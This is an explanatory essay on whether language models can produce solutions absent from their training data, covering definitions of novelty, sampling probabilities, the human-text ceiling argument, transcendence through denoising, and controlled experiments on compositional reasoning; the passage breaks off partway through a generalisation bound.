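# Can language models find solutions outside their training data, and what does training on their own solutions change?

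## What "outside the training data" can mean

Large language models are programs that produce text, and they get their abilities mainly from a very large body of human writing, the training corpus. Researchers disagree about whether such a program can solve a problem whose solution nobody has written down. The answer affects how much these models could add to mathematics, science and engineering. It also bears on a method of improving them in which a model attempts problems and is then trained on the answers that an automatic test accepts. Researchers disagree partly because people use the phrase "outside the training data" to mean at least four different things, and a model may do one of them easily and another hardly ever.

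### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the fragment "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. Once "all" is in place the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, and "the" now gets 0.77. The probability of a whole text is the product of these numbers:

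P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

So the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A neural network calculates these probabilities. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion of them.

To write an answer, the software picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, lists the usual variants. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Truncated sampling picks from only the most probable tokens, either a fixed number of them or just enough to make up, say, 90% of the probability. The temperature, T, changes how often rare tokens come up. The network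 gives each token w a score s(w), and the token's probability is exp(s(w)/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, so a high T flattens the probabilities and a low T sharpens them.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the corpus one token at a time, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. Llama 3.1's corpus held over 15 trillion tokens. In open models, most of the corpus comes from web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. We can treat these texts as samples from a training distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible text. During pretraining, the model's own probabilities come to resemble this distribution. Pretraining doesn't reward correctness, so if a mistake is common in the corpus, the model learns to assign it a high probability.

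Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and match people's preferences. Next comes reinforcement learning with a checker, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a checker (a program, a proof assistant, the rules of a game or another model) judges them, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into the Olmo 3 models, counts generating attempts and learning from them as separate workloads. Unlike pretraining, this stage can train the model towards an answer that appears in no corpus, because the checker may accept one. Olmo 3's developers also used about 4.9 million processor-hours to generate synthetic data, which is training text produced by a model or program. Training data therefore includes more than text written by people,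 and the dispute is mostly about the part that people wrote. The base model is the model as it was before the further training being discussed.

### Four senses of "outside"

In the weakest sense, a text is outside the training data if its exact wording appears nowhere in the corpus. Almost any long output meets this test. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the share of short word sequences in a model's output that did not appear in its training data. In stories by a model with 7 billion parameters, the share was 17% for four-word sequences, 42% for five and 68% for six. They did not measure longer sequences because nearly all of those are new. Raising the temperature increased the share of new sequences, but beyond some point the writing got worse. This measure also counts a paraphrase as new, so *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic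 similarity* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a text is novel only if it does not repeat the training data in meaning either.

A solution can also be outside the training data in the sense of being improbable, either under the training distribution or under the model. Researchers call a problem or a solution out of distribution when the training distribution would never or almost never produce it. Nobody can calculate that probability for a corpus the size of the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch, letter by letter, on children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Those stories should contain no typing errors, so a typing error is out of distribution for that model. By contrast, anyone who can run a model can estimate the probability it assigns to a solution. The two probabilities can differ, and generalisation consists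 of the cases where a model assigns a fairly high probability to a solution that the training distribution would almost never produce.

A solution can also be outside the training data by composition, meaning that it combines known parts in a new way. Each step appears somewhere in the corpus, but nobody has put the steps together. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, distinguish two abilities of this kind. One is applying a familiar procedure beyond the range of the examples, such as dividing 1555 by 171 after learning long division on two-digit numbers. The other is combining parts learned separately, as when a child who knows "black" and "dog" understands "black dog".

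In the strongest sense, a solution is outside the training data if it needs a part, usually a concept, that the data lacks altogether. This sense is also the hardest to pin down, because it depends on what counts as a part. A corpus of mathematics that stopped in 1800 would contain whole numbers under addition and rearrangements of objects, but not the general concept of a group, which covers both. Yet one can define a group in words that any reader in 1800 knew, as a collection of things, a rule for combining any two of them, and a few conditions on the rule. Every new idea is a recombination if the parts are words, but hardly any is if the parts are finished theorems. Anyone who claims that models cannot find solutions outside their data in this sense therefore has to specify what counts as a part before the claim can be tested.

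Three examples show how widely the senses differ. The first is a multiplication problem with two random twenty-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ such pairs, so a corpus of 10¹³ tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them. The second is a proof that connects two distant fields of mathematics, and the third is a new mathematical concept.

| | Absent word for word | Improbable under the model | New combination of known parts | Needs a part the corpus lacks |
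|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two random twenty-digit numbers | Almost certainly | Depends on the model and on whether it writes out its working | Only as a longer run of a familiar procedure | No |
| Proof joining two distant fields | Yes | Usually, by an amount that takes measurement | Yes | No, if every lemma is already in print |
| New mathematical concept | Yes | Usually, and often extremely | In the wording of its definition | Yes, at the level of concepts |

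The entry on written working matters for arithmetic. A model that has to state a forty-digit product at once must produce something that wasn't in its training data. If it first writes a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer, it can use single-digit steps that appear throughout that data. People argue most about the proof. It is new in three senses and old in the fourth, so a sceptic can call it old and an enthusiast can call it new without either making a factual mistake.

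### How improbable is a solution?

A language model can produce almost any proof with some non-zero probability. The formula for token probabilities uses the exponential function, which is positive for every finite score, so every token and every finite string of tokens gets some probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash*. The exceptions come from sampling rules that truncate the distribution, which set the probability of the discarded tokens to zero. In practice, what matters is how probable a solution is, because a non-zero probability can be too small to be useful. A program that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce any given proof of 1,000 tokens with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰.

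For that the probability of one exact text is the wrong quantity. If each token of a perfectly ordinary page of 1,000 tokens has a probability of one half, the page as a whole has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A problem usually has a vast number of correct answers that differ in wording or method, and Wu and colleagues add up the probability over all of them. Call the sum p: the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. If k samples are independent, the chance that at least one of them is correct is

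pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, the chance that at least one sample succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If p is one in a billion, that chance falls to about one in a million, and it would take some 690 million samples to raise it to 50%. The model can produce both solutions, but only the first is practical to find with an ordinary number of samples.

The measure became common with Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote 164 programming problems by hand and ran each attempted program against a set of tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. They report that the model's p was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on three of the problems. By the formula, a hundred samples are practically certain to solve each of the first two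 and have about a 39% chance of solving the third. The value of p also depends on the sampling settings. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

Putting an estimate of p from a few samples into the formula gives a biased result, so Chen and colleagues draw n = 200 samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible k-sized selections that include at least one correct sample. The formula also doesn't work on a p averaged over problems. Suppose one model has p = 0.5 on each of two problems, and another has p = 1 on the first and p = 0 on the second. Both average 50% with one sample, but with ten samples the first model averages 99.9% and the second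 still averages 50%.

We also learn little about very small probabilities from failing to observe a solution. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence that p, its probability of success on each attempt, is below about 0.0004. The experiment would probably have the same result whether p was one in a hundred thousand or one in a googol.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

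Much of the literature on AI and novelty borrows from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who classified new ideas by how they depart from old ones. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within the rules of an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a "conceptual space". Transformational creativity changes one of those rules. For example, chemists once assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. August Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up a branch of chemistry that the older rule had excluded.

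Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A model that derives a known theorem missing from its training data has produced an idea that is new only in the first sense.

Boden's three types of creativity correspond only loosely to the four senses. Combinational creativity is composition, and transformational creativity is close to the sense in which a solution needs a missing concept. Exploratory creativity includes both the long multiplication and much serious research, and Boden thinks most professional scientists and artists spend nearly all their time on it. *OMEGA*, a benchmark of mathematics problems, takes its three axes from Boden's types.

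Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest kind for a computer. Producing combinations is easy, but picking out the interesting ones takes extensive knowledge of the world, which no program had in 2009. Pretraining on trillions of tokens has removed much of that obstacle, and the doubts are now about transformational creativity. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that models which rely on a given distribution can show combinational or exploratory creativity at most. That conclusion requires a clear distinction between working within the rules and changing them. Boden says there is none, because even a trivial rule change allows structures that were impossible before. The distinction is even harder to draw for a language model, because nobody has written down the rules of the space it samples from.

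In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden describes the deepest creativity as thinking something that one's conceptual spaces had made unthinkable. Nothing is strictly unthinkable for a system that gives every string some probability, so "could not have" has to become "almost never would have", which again depends on the size of p.

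### Interpolation and extrapolation

According to a popular geometric argument, neural networks interpolate between their training examples and fail when they have to extrapolate. Interpolation usually means handling a new point that lies inside the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. Handling a point outside the hull is extrapolation.

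Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this definition works poorly when data have many dimensions. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. A new point will almost surely fall outside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is about 50 points for 20 dimensions, 11 trillion for 100, and 6 × 10²⁷ for 200. Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues examined a few dimensions at a time from a trained image network's 512-dimensional internal representation. Using ten dimensions, they found that 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but only 1% did when they used thirty. Networks still classify such images well, so being outside the hull cannot explain why a model fails.

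Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the raw count of dimensions is misleading. In small networks that classified digits and photographs, compressing the 128 numbers of the last hidden layer to eight, or even four, did not reduce accuracy. Most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space, so on this account the networks interpolate. But Bonnasse-Gahot also found that hull membership was the wrong criterion, and that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better. Although the two papers disagree about whether to call this interpolation, both found that hull membership does not determine how well a model will do.

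Both deal with images, and the geometric argument is even weaker for text. A proof has no coordinates until a network assigns them, so whether it lies inside the hull depends on the choice of network and layer. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) still argue in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that a task is beyond language models if, among other things, it requires leaving the hull of the training data. Their evidence is that a model's scripts generated unrealistic readings for an electrical circuit. The readings obeyed Ohm's law to within about 10⁻¹⁶ ohms, while real measurements were off by several thousandths of an ohm. This is a fair warning against invented data, but it does not show that the hull was the cause, because the model had no access to the circuit. A physicist without access would also have had to make up the noise.

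The philosopher Toby Ord offers a more useful version in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). Data often lie on a line or surface within a larger space, and Ord uses "hyperpolation" to mean stepping off that line or surface in a direction none of the examples point to. A learner that prefers simple explanations can sometimes do this. Suppose all the data lie along one line and fit the curve cos(√(x² + 400)). The 400 looks arbitrary until one reads it as y² with y = 20. The curve is then a slice through cos(√(x² + y²)), which has the shape of the circular ripples a stone makes in a pond, and the full function is simpler than the slice. Ord suspected that generative models were poor at hyperpolation, and found it suggestive that none had yet produced a new result in mathematics or science. AI systems have since produced such results, which removes that support for his suspicion.

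### Search

Ord also asks how evolution got from single cells to eyes and wings, which lie far off any surface through the earlier forms of life. Evolution has to specify something new and test whether it is any good. Mutation can specify it, because a series of small changes to DNA can in principle lead to any sequence, and the environment tests the result. Search in AI has the same structure. It proposes candidates, checks them, and keeps those that pass or score best, usually as starting points for further proposals. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) recasts Boden's three kinds of creativity as three search operations, which change the source of ideas, the candidate solution or the rules.

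A search can find a solution its designers never considered. Boden recounts how a team at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary program to develop oscillator circuits in real hardware. The winning circuit, which the checker had kept, turned out to be a primitive radio receiver. It picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor and passed it on.

Sampling a thousand answers and checking each one is the simplest kind of search, since no attempt builds on an earlier one. Keeping partial results can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a proof needs three unusual steps, and the model has a one in a thousand chance of finding each. The chance of finding all three in a single answer is one in a billion, so a success takes a billion attempts on average. If a checker can confirm each step separately, and the model continues from the confirmed ones, the average falls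 to about 3,000. This reduction is possible only if the checker can recognise a correct step before the proof is complete.

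## Arguments that human text sets a ceiling, and the replies

Because language models learn from human writing, many people conclude that the writers set an upper limit on what the models can do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching human text.
2. A model that matched human text perfectly would write what people write.
3. People have not written superhuman solutions.
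4. So the model will not write them either.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models after pretraining, argues that supervised fine-tuning has a ceiling. In this method, a model learns to reproduce an expert's worked examples, and the guide concludes that such a model "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". On this account, imitation can teach a model whatever the expert can demonstrate, but it can't teach work that the expert can judge but not produce. Some sceptics go further and argue that a program built to predict the next token can at best reshuffle ideas people have already had. Goedecke describes this view, which he rejects, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*

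The claim about what pretraining rewards is correct. For each token, the model's loss is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text follows a distribution p and the model's probabilities form a distribution q, then

average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce. D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's. It reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are equal, so a perfect match is the best possible result. Reinforcement learning with a checker has a different target, so the argument applies only to models that have learned purely from human examples.

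### Predicting text and writing it

A model that matched human text perfectly would not necessarily be limited to human-level ability. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting all the text on the internet takes more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* includes the example of a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". Whoever wrote the list picked the primes first and only had to multiply them, but a model reads the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows. With larger primes, a model that cannot factor might have to spread its probability over a thousand candidates, which would add about 10 bits of loss per line compared with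 a model that can. Training therefore rewards factoring, although nobody who wrote such a list had to do it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect models to factor large numbers, but he argues that training can reward abilities beyond human ones.

More ordinary text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what researchers observed in an experiment, but a model has to predict those results from the description of the method. People also spend hours writing a passage that a model must predict token by token. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses this difference between writing and predicting text to answer the ceiling argument.

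In all these cases the author knew something that the preceding text doesn't reveal. A model that matched human text perfectly would complete "8633," with the right factors. For large numbers that would be a superhuman ability, even though a person could have written each completed line. So a model that writes what people write isn't necessarily limited to what people can do.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that we can learn little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a real system will reach. Another reader complained that the title is about how models work, while the examples only concern the training task. Yudkowsky clarified that training rewards models for solving some tasks that require more than human-level ability. This refutes a ceiling in principle, but doesn't show how far any actual model will get.

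A model's writing does not always show the abilities it uses to predict text. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can predict a person's errors and makes them when she plays that person, though she is not as error-prone herself. Similarly, a model that continues a weak student's homework should include the student's mistakes. This matters most for unsolved problems. In human text, the statement of an unsolved problem is usually followed by a discussion of its difficulty, a partial result or a failed proof, so a faithful imitator would write one of those. The ceiling argument keeps some force here, because training a model to predict human text does little to make it write down a solution, even if it could find one.

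Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a historical version of the prediction argument in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars but never found the laws behind its motion, which Johannes Kepler later worked out from Brahe's data. A model that knew only texts from before 1602 and had to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better the more accurately it predicted Mars's position. Training would therefore strengthen any part of the model that captured how planets move, whether or not Brahe understood that motion himself.

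However, a model can predict well without learning the true law. Astronomers before Kepler predicted the positions of planets fairly well with combinations of circles, and a network might learn a similarly indirect method. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. They claim only that nothing in principle prevents a model from surpassing the people it learns to predict.

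### Students and teachers

Almost by definition, people have not written superhuman solutions, but they have written down methods, which a reader can apply to problems the author never tried. In June 2026 the machine-learning researcher François Fleuret made a related point, that the text records people having new ideas. If a corpus includes a mathematician's early and late papers, a model that predicts the late papers from the early ones has to learn something about the steps between them. However, published proofs leave out most of the failed attempts, so the corpus contains many more results than records of how people searched for them.

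Goedecke replies to the sceptics that people also get new ideas by recombining what they have read and experienced, so dependence on earlier material can't by itself rule out new ideas. He was still surprised that models had produced no notable ideas or interesting mathematics, but the results of 2026 have made that observation out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people also predict their next sensory inputs, so knowing that a system is a predictor isn't enough to know what it can do. These comparisons rebut the claim that recombination is a handicap only for machines, but they don't show that models recombine ideas as well as people do.

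Yudkowsky and Soares say that a student can exceed a teacher by learning the teacher's general skills and then using them faster and with fewer errors, or for a purpose the teacher never thought of. Their historical examples are less convincing than this argument. IBM's Deep Blue beat its programmers at chess by using a search procedure they wrote, not by learning to imitate them. AlphaGo surpassed the best human Go players after studying human games, but it also trained by playing against itself.

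Distillation, which trains one model to match the outputs of another, provides a closer test. In *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026), the student model scored higher than its teacher in most settings, for example 36.2 against 35.3 on mathematics with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and 59.3 against 57.2 with GPT-OSS-20B. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two were level on mathematics and the teacher scored slightly higher on code. The gains are small, and the student was not purely copying, because it learned on text it had sampled itself. Even so, the results count against the claim that a student can never outperform its teacher.

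### Transcendence

A model can also beat its teachers because their mistakes cancel out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for any case in which a model outperforms the best of the experts who produced its data. They start by proving a version of the ceiling. Suppose k experts answer the same kinds of questions equally often, and a model learns the mixture of their answers perfectly. If R₁, …, R_k are the experts' average scores, then the model's score is

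R = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so a model that samples from the learned probabilities as they stand never beats the best expert.

Lowering the temperature removes this limit. The model then gives its most probable answer almost every time, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Suppose five judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

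10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If a model learns from the answers of five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, it will be right 60% of the time if it samples from their answers and 68% of the time if it gives the most common one. With 101 such judges, the most common answer is right about 98% of the time. But if the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 60% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy when each judge is usually wrong. Five independent judges who are each right 40% of the time have a correct majority only 32% of the time.

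Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess, without showing them the board or the rules. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent would be expected to score about 95% of the available points.

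Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player might blunder in these positions. Different players make different blunders, so the good move is the most common choice.

The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. In common positions, the moves in its training games were less varied than those in the lower-rated games. Zhang and colleagues propose that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. If so, stronger players share more of their mistakes, and a majority vote cannot remove a mistake that most of them make. They also state that the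 experiment gives no evidence that a model can find a solution beyond a human expert's ability. Every move the networks favoured was one that many weak players had found.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this mechanism "skill denoising" and add two others. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could know them from pretraining, and generated texts by simulated experts who each knew some of the facts. In the denoising test, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. GPT-2, a small model, answered more than 80% of questions correctly after training on texts from 100 such experts. The wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, so the right answer could be the most common without being the majority.

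In "skill selection", experts may share misconceptions, but each knows some subjects well and writes mostly about those. A model can then learn cryptography from cryptographers and law from lawyers. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model reached near-perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects. Abreu and colleagues prove that a necessary condition with two experts is that the one who writes more about a question tends to answer it better. Much of the web might not meet this condition, since people also write a lot about subjects they don't understand.

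"Skill generalization" means answering questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask which river runs through a person's birthplace, when one expert knows where the person was born and another knows the town's river. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples whose parts were both known to a single expert. The model then answered 34% of the questions that combined different experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Rephrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact in a chain of thought, it scored more than 60%, because at least one expert knew each step.

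Two-step questions of this kind are an example of composition, and the model answered them after learning from experts, none of whom could answer them alone. Imitation still limits a base model that matches its authors perfectly and samples at the ordinary temperature. Such a model will do no better than the best of its authors on the kinds of questions they all answered equally often. Better sampling, varied expertise and composition can each raise it above that limit. But none has been shown to supply a concept that every author lacked, and Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" outside their framework.

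### Learning over months

People usually take months or years to develop a new concept, and what they learn early on changes how they think later. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes argues that a model with fixed parameters cannot copy this process by imitating people. He uses "continual learning" to mean lasting changes to a learner's parameters that build on one another and produce new ways of understanding. He distinguishes this from just keeping track of new information.

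Byrnes's main example is a deep Q-network, a program that learns video games by trial and error. A second network, similar to a language model, is trained to predict the program's moves as it goes from random to expert play over a million steps. The second network's parameters are then frozen. Byrnes expects it to reproduce the play it was trained on, but not to keep improving as the original would with more training. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could infer the original's learning rule and run it. But a real network has a fixed number of layers, and Byrnes thinks the temporary calculations in those layers cannot reproduce millions of changes to another network's parameters.

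Byrnes applies the same reasoning to mathematics. He predicts that a model trained on a corpus without any linear algebra, the study of matrices and related objects, could not extend the subject if it were then given the textbooks as input. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them, and the model has to make sense of the whole input again within the same few layers each time it produces a token. He thinks notes would not help, because they only make the textbook longer. A human student's brain, by contrast, changes during the course, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week is clear by the tenth.

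If Byrnes is right, the limit applies mainly to solutions that need a concept missing from the training data. He accepts that models can combine familiar ideas in new ways, and he says he is not concluding that they can never become superintelligent.

One reader replied that notes do more than Byrnes allows. When a model writes down a conclusion, the output of its last layers becomes input to its first, so a long chain of thought can contain far more successive steps than the network has layers. A well-chosen explanation might let later steps start from the new concept instead of working it out again. The reader conceded that current models were bad at this but thought reinforcement learning could improve it. Byrnes answered that no explanation could convey a subject like linear algebra in a single pass through the layers. He granted that a model could in principle carry out any computation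 with enough written working, so they disagree about what is practical. He had no experiment on linear algebra to settle the question.

Another reader placed the limit in the transformer, the type of network used in most language models. A transformer with D layers can carry out only on the order of D successive learning steps in one pass, whatever data it trained on. If that is the obstacle, it doesn't come from human text, and a different architecture might remove it. A third reader reported that a small network with an internal memory, trained to imitate a simple trial-and-error learner for 50 steps, kept learning successfully to step 100. That learner only has to count its choices and track their average rewards, which is far simpler than inventing a field of mathematics. Byrnes proposed a better test, in which the training data stops while the teacher is still improving, to see whether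 the imitator surpasses everything it was shown. He knew of no study in which one had.

Further training is a more direct remedy because it changes the parameters. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that whatever a model learns within a conversation disappears when the conversation ends, but suggests that methods for updating the parameters may be closer than people assume. One of Byrnes's readers described a slower arrangement, in which a model works for some months with an input of up to 10 million tokens, roughly what a teacher says in a year. Developers would then add its successful results to the next training run, so later models would learn from them even though each model stays fixed.

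Such updates can also do damage. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that new learning can disrupt old skills, and that old learning can make a network less able to acquire new ones. It cites findings that retraining a network's output layers can fairly easily restore its performance on earlier tasks, which suggests that some of the lost knowledge is still there. A system also has to use the new facts it stores. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a test called ImprintBench because earlier tests did not show whether a system could combine new facts with old knowledge or revise beliefs that the new facts made obsolete.

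Byrnes agrees that repeated training, if it worked, would count as continual learning, though he would credit the training program rather than imitation. He doubts that a closed group of language models could use it to invent useful concepts and build them into their own parameters. When a reader pointed to a system that used the proof assistant Lean to check its mathematics, Byrnes replied that human mathematicians had made progress for centuries without such a checker.

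## Small models trained on data the researchers control

Researchers have to test what a real network does with a problem outside its training data, because arguments about imitation cannot settle it. These tests require knowing what the training data contained, which nobody can check reliably for trillions of tokens of web text. A model that answers correctly may have combined facts it learned separately, or it may have seen the answer on a web page. Some researchers therefore generate the whole training set themselves, usually with a short program, and train a small model on it from scratch, so they can prove that a test item was absent. Others add invented facts or tasks to a pretrained model's training, which gives a weaker guarantee that the test items are new to the model but lets them study larger models.

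In most of these experiments, the researchers teach a model individual steps, withhold certain combinations, lengths or formats, and then test the model on what they withheld. A model that solves the withheld combinations has composed the steps in ways it was not trained on.

### Two functions, with and without written steps

Suppose f adds 3 to a digit and g multiplies a digit by 7, and both keep only the last digit of the result. A model trains on all twenty single-step facts, including f(4) = 7 and g(7) = 9. Researchers then ask it for g(f(4)), which is not in its training data.

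If the model can write out its working, it can solve this new problem in two steps that both appear in its training data. It first writes "f(4) = 7". The 7 is now part of the text, so the model only has to complete "g(7) =", and it answers 9. The model must also have learned to start with the inner function and carry the result forward. The twenty facts don't teach this, so researchers often add worked examples that use other combinations.

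Without written steps, the model must work out the 7 internally and then look up g(7) to produce the 9, all in one pass through its layers. If training stored the facts about g in early layers and the facts about f in later ones, the model gets the 7 only after the layers that could look up g(7). Training on single facts doesn't push the network to store them in a useful order, since each fact takes only one lookup. The network could memorise the combined answers instead, but twenty functions on ten digits give 200 single-step facts, 4,000 two-step questions and 80,000 three-step questions.

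In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a version of this test on larger models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models could recall those facts almost perfectly and usually combined them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance.

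The order of storage cannot fully explain the failure, because about half of the pairs should have been in the right order by luck, and the model should have been able to combine those. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into the upper layers, and accuracy stayed near chance. But models could combine two new facts without written steps if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. A model that fails in an artificial setup may therefore still be able to combine facts in other circumstances.

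### Failures on withheld combinations

The best-known early result is in *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of up to 3 by 3 or 4 by 2 digits. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps of long multiplication did not help with problems that needed more steps or more intermediate results than those in training. Much longer training did not help either, though it cost $50,000 without the written steps and $40,000 with them.

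Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model was matching pieces of calculations it had seen. The partial calculations needed for a test problem appeared more often in the training data when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size not covered in training, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the steps.

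They also argued that mistakes accumulate. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and let c be the greatest chance of getting from a wrong intermediate result back to a right one. Then the chance s_n of being correct after n steps satisfies

s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) × s_{n−1} + c

For a long calculation, this upper limit approaches c/(c + ε). If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, the limit is about 1%. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, which is reasonable if a model can only recover by luck. A model that rereads its work and corrects mistakes could have a much larger c. If c were 9% and ε were still 1%, the limit would be 90%, so the argument doesn't rule out long calculations by models that can find their own errors.

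In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a simpler task and controlled all the training data in their main experiments. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPL into NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPL into PPLA. Doing the first and then the second gives CCYN, with NCCY as the written intermediate step. Each problem applies two operations in order, and an operation can be used twice, so there are four kinds of problem. Models trained on three kinds solved 100% of new problems of those kinds, but only 0.01% of problems of the fourth.

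When the withheld combination was the alphabet operation done twice, the models wrote the correct intermediate step and then gave a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models copied the most similar sequence they had seen, in which the alphabet operation came first and the position operation second. In the three combinations used for training, when the alphabet operation came first, the position operation always came second, so a model could ignore the second instruction in those cases and still get every training example right.

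Changes in length caused failures too. Models trained only on four-letter strings got none of the three-letter or five-letter problems right, and often added or dropped letters to reach four. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on two-step problems. Llama 3 8B then failed every one-step and three-step problem, and Qwen3-14B solved only 0.26% of the three-step ones. On problems with a withheld combination, Llama solved 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%, so pretraining on a large corpus did not remove the difficulty.

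We can learn little from some of the other zeros. In one test, the models had never seen one of the operations, so no learner could have known what its symbol meant. The models also quickly learned to handle the missing combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data for further training.

Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. If B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

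test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

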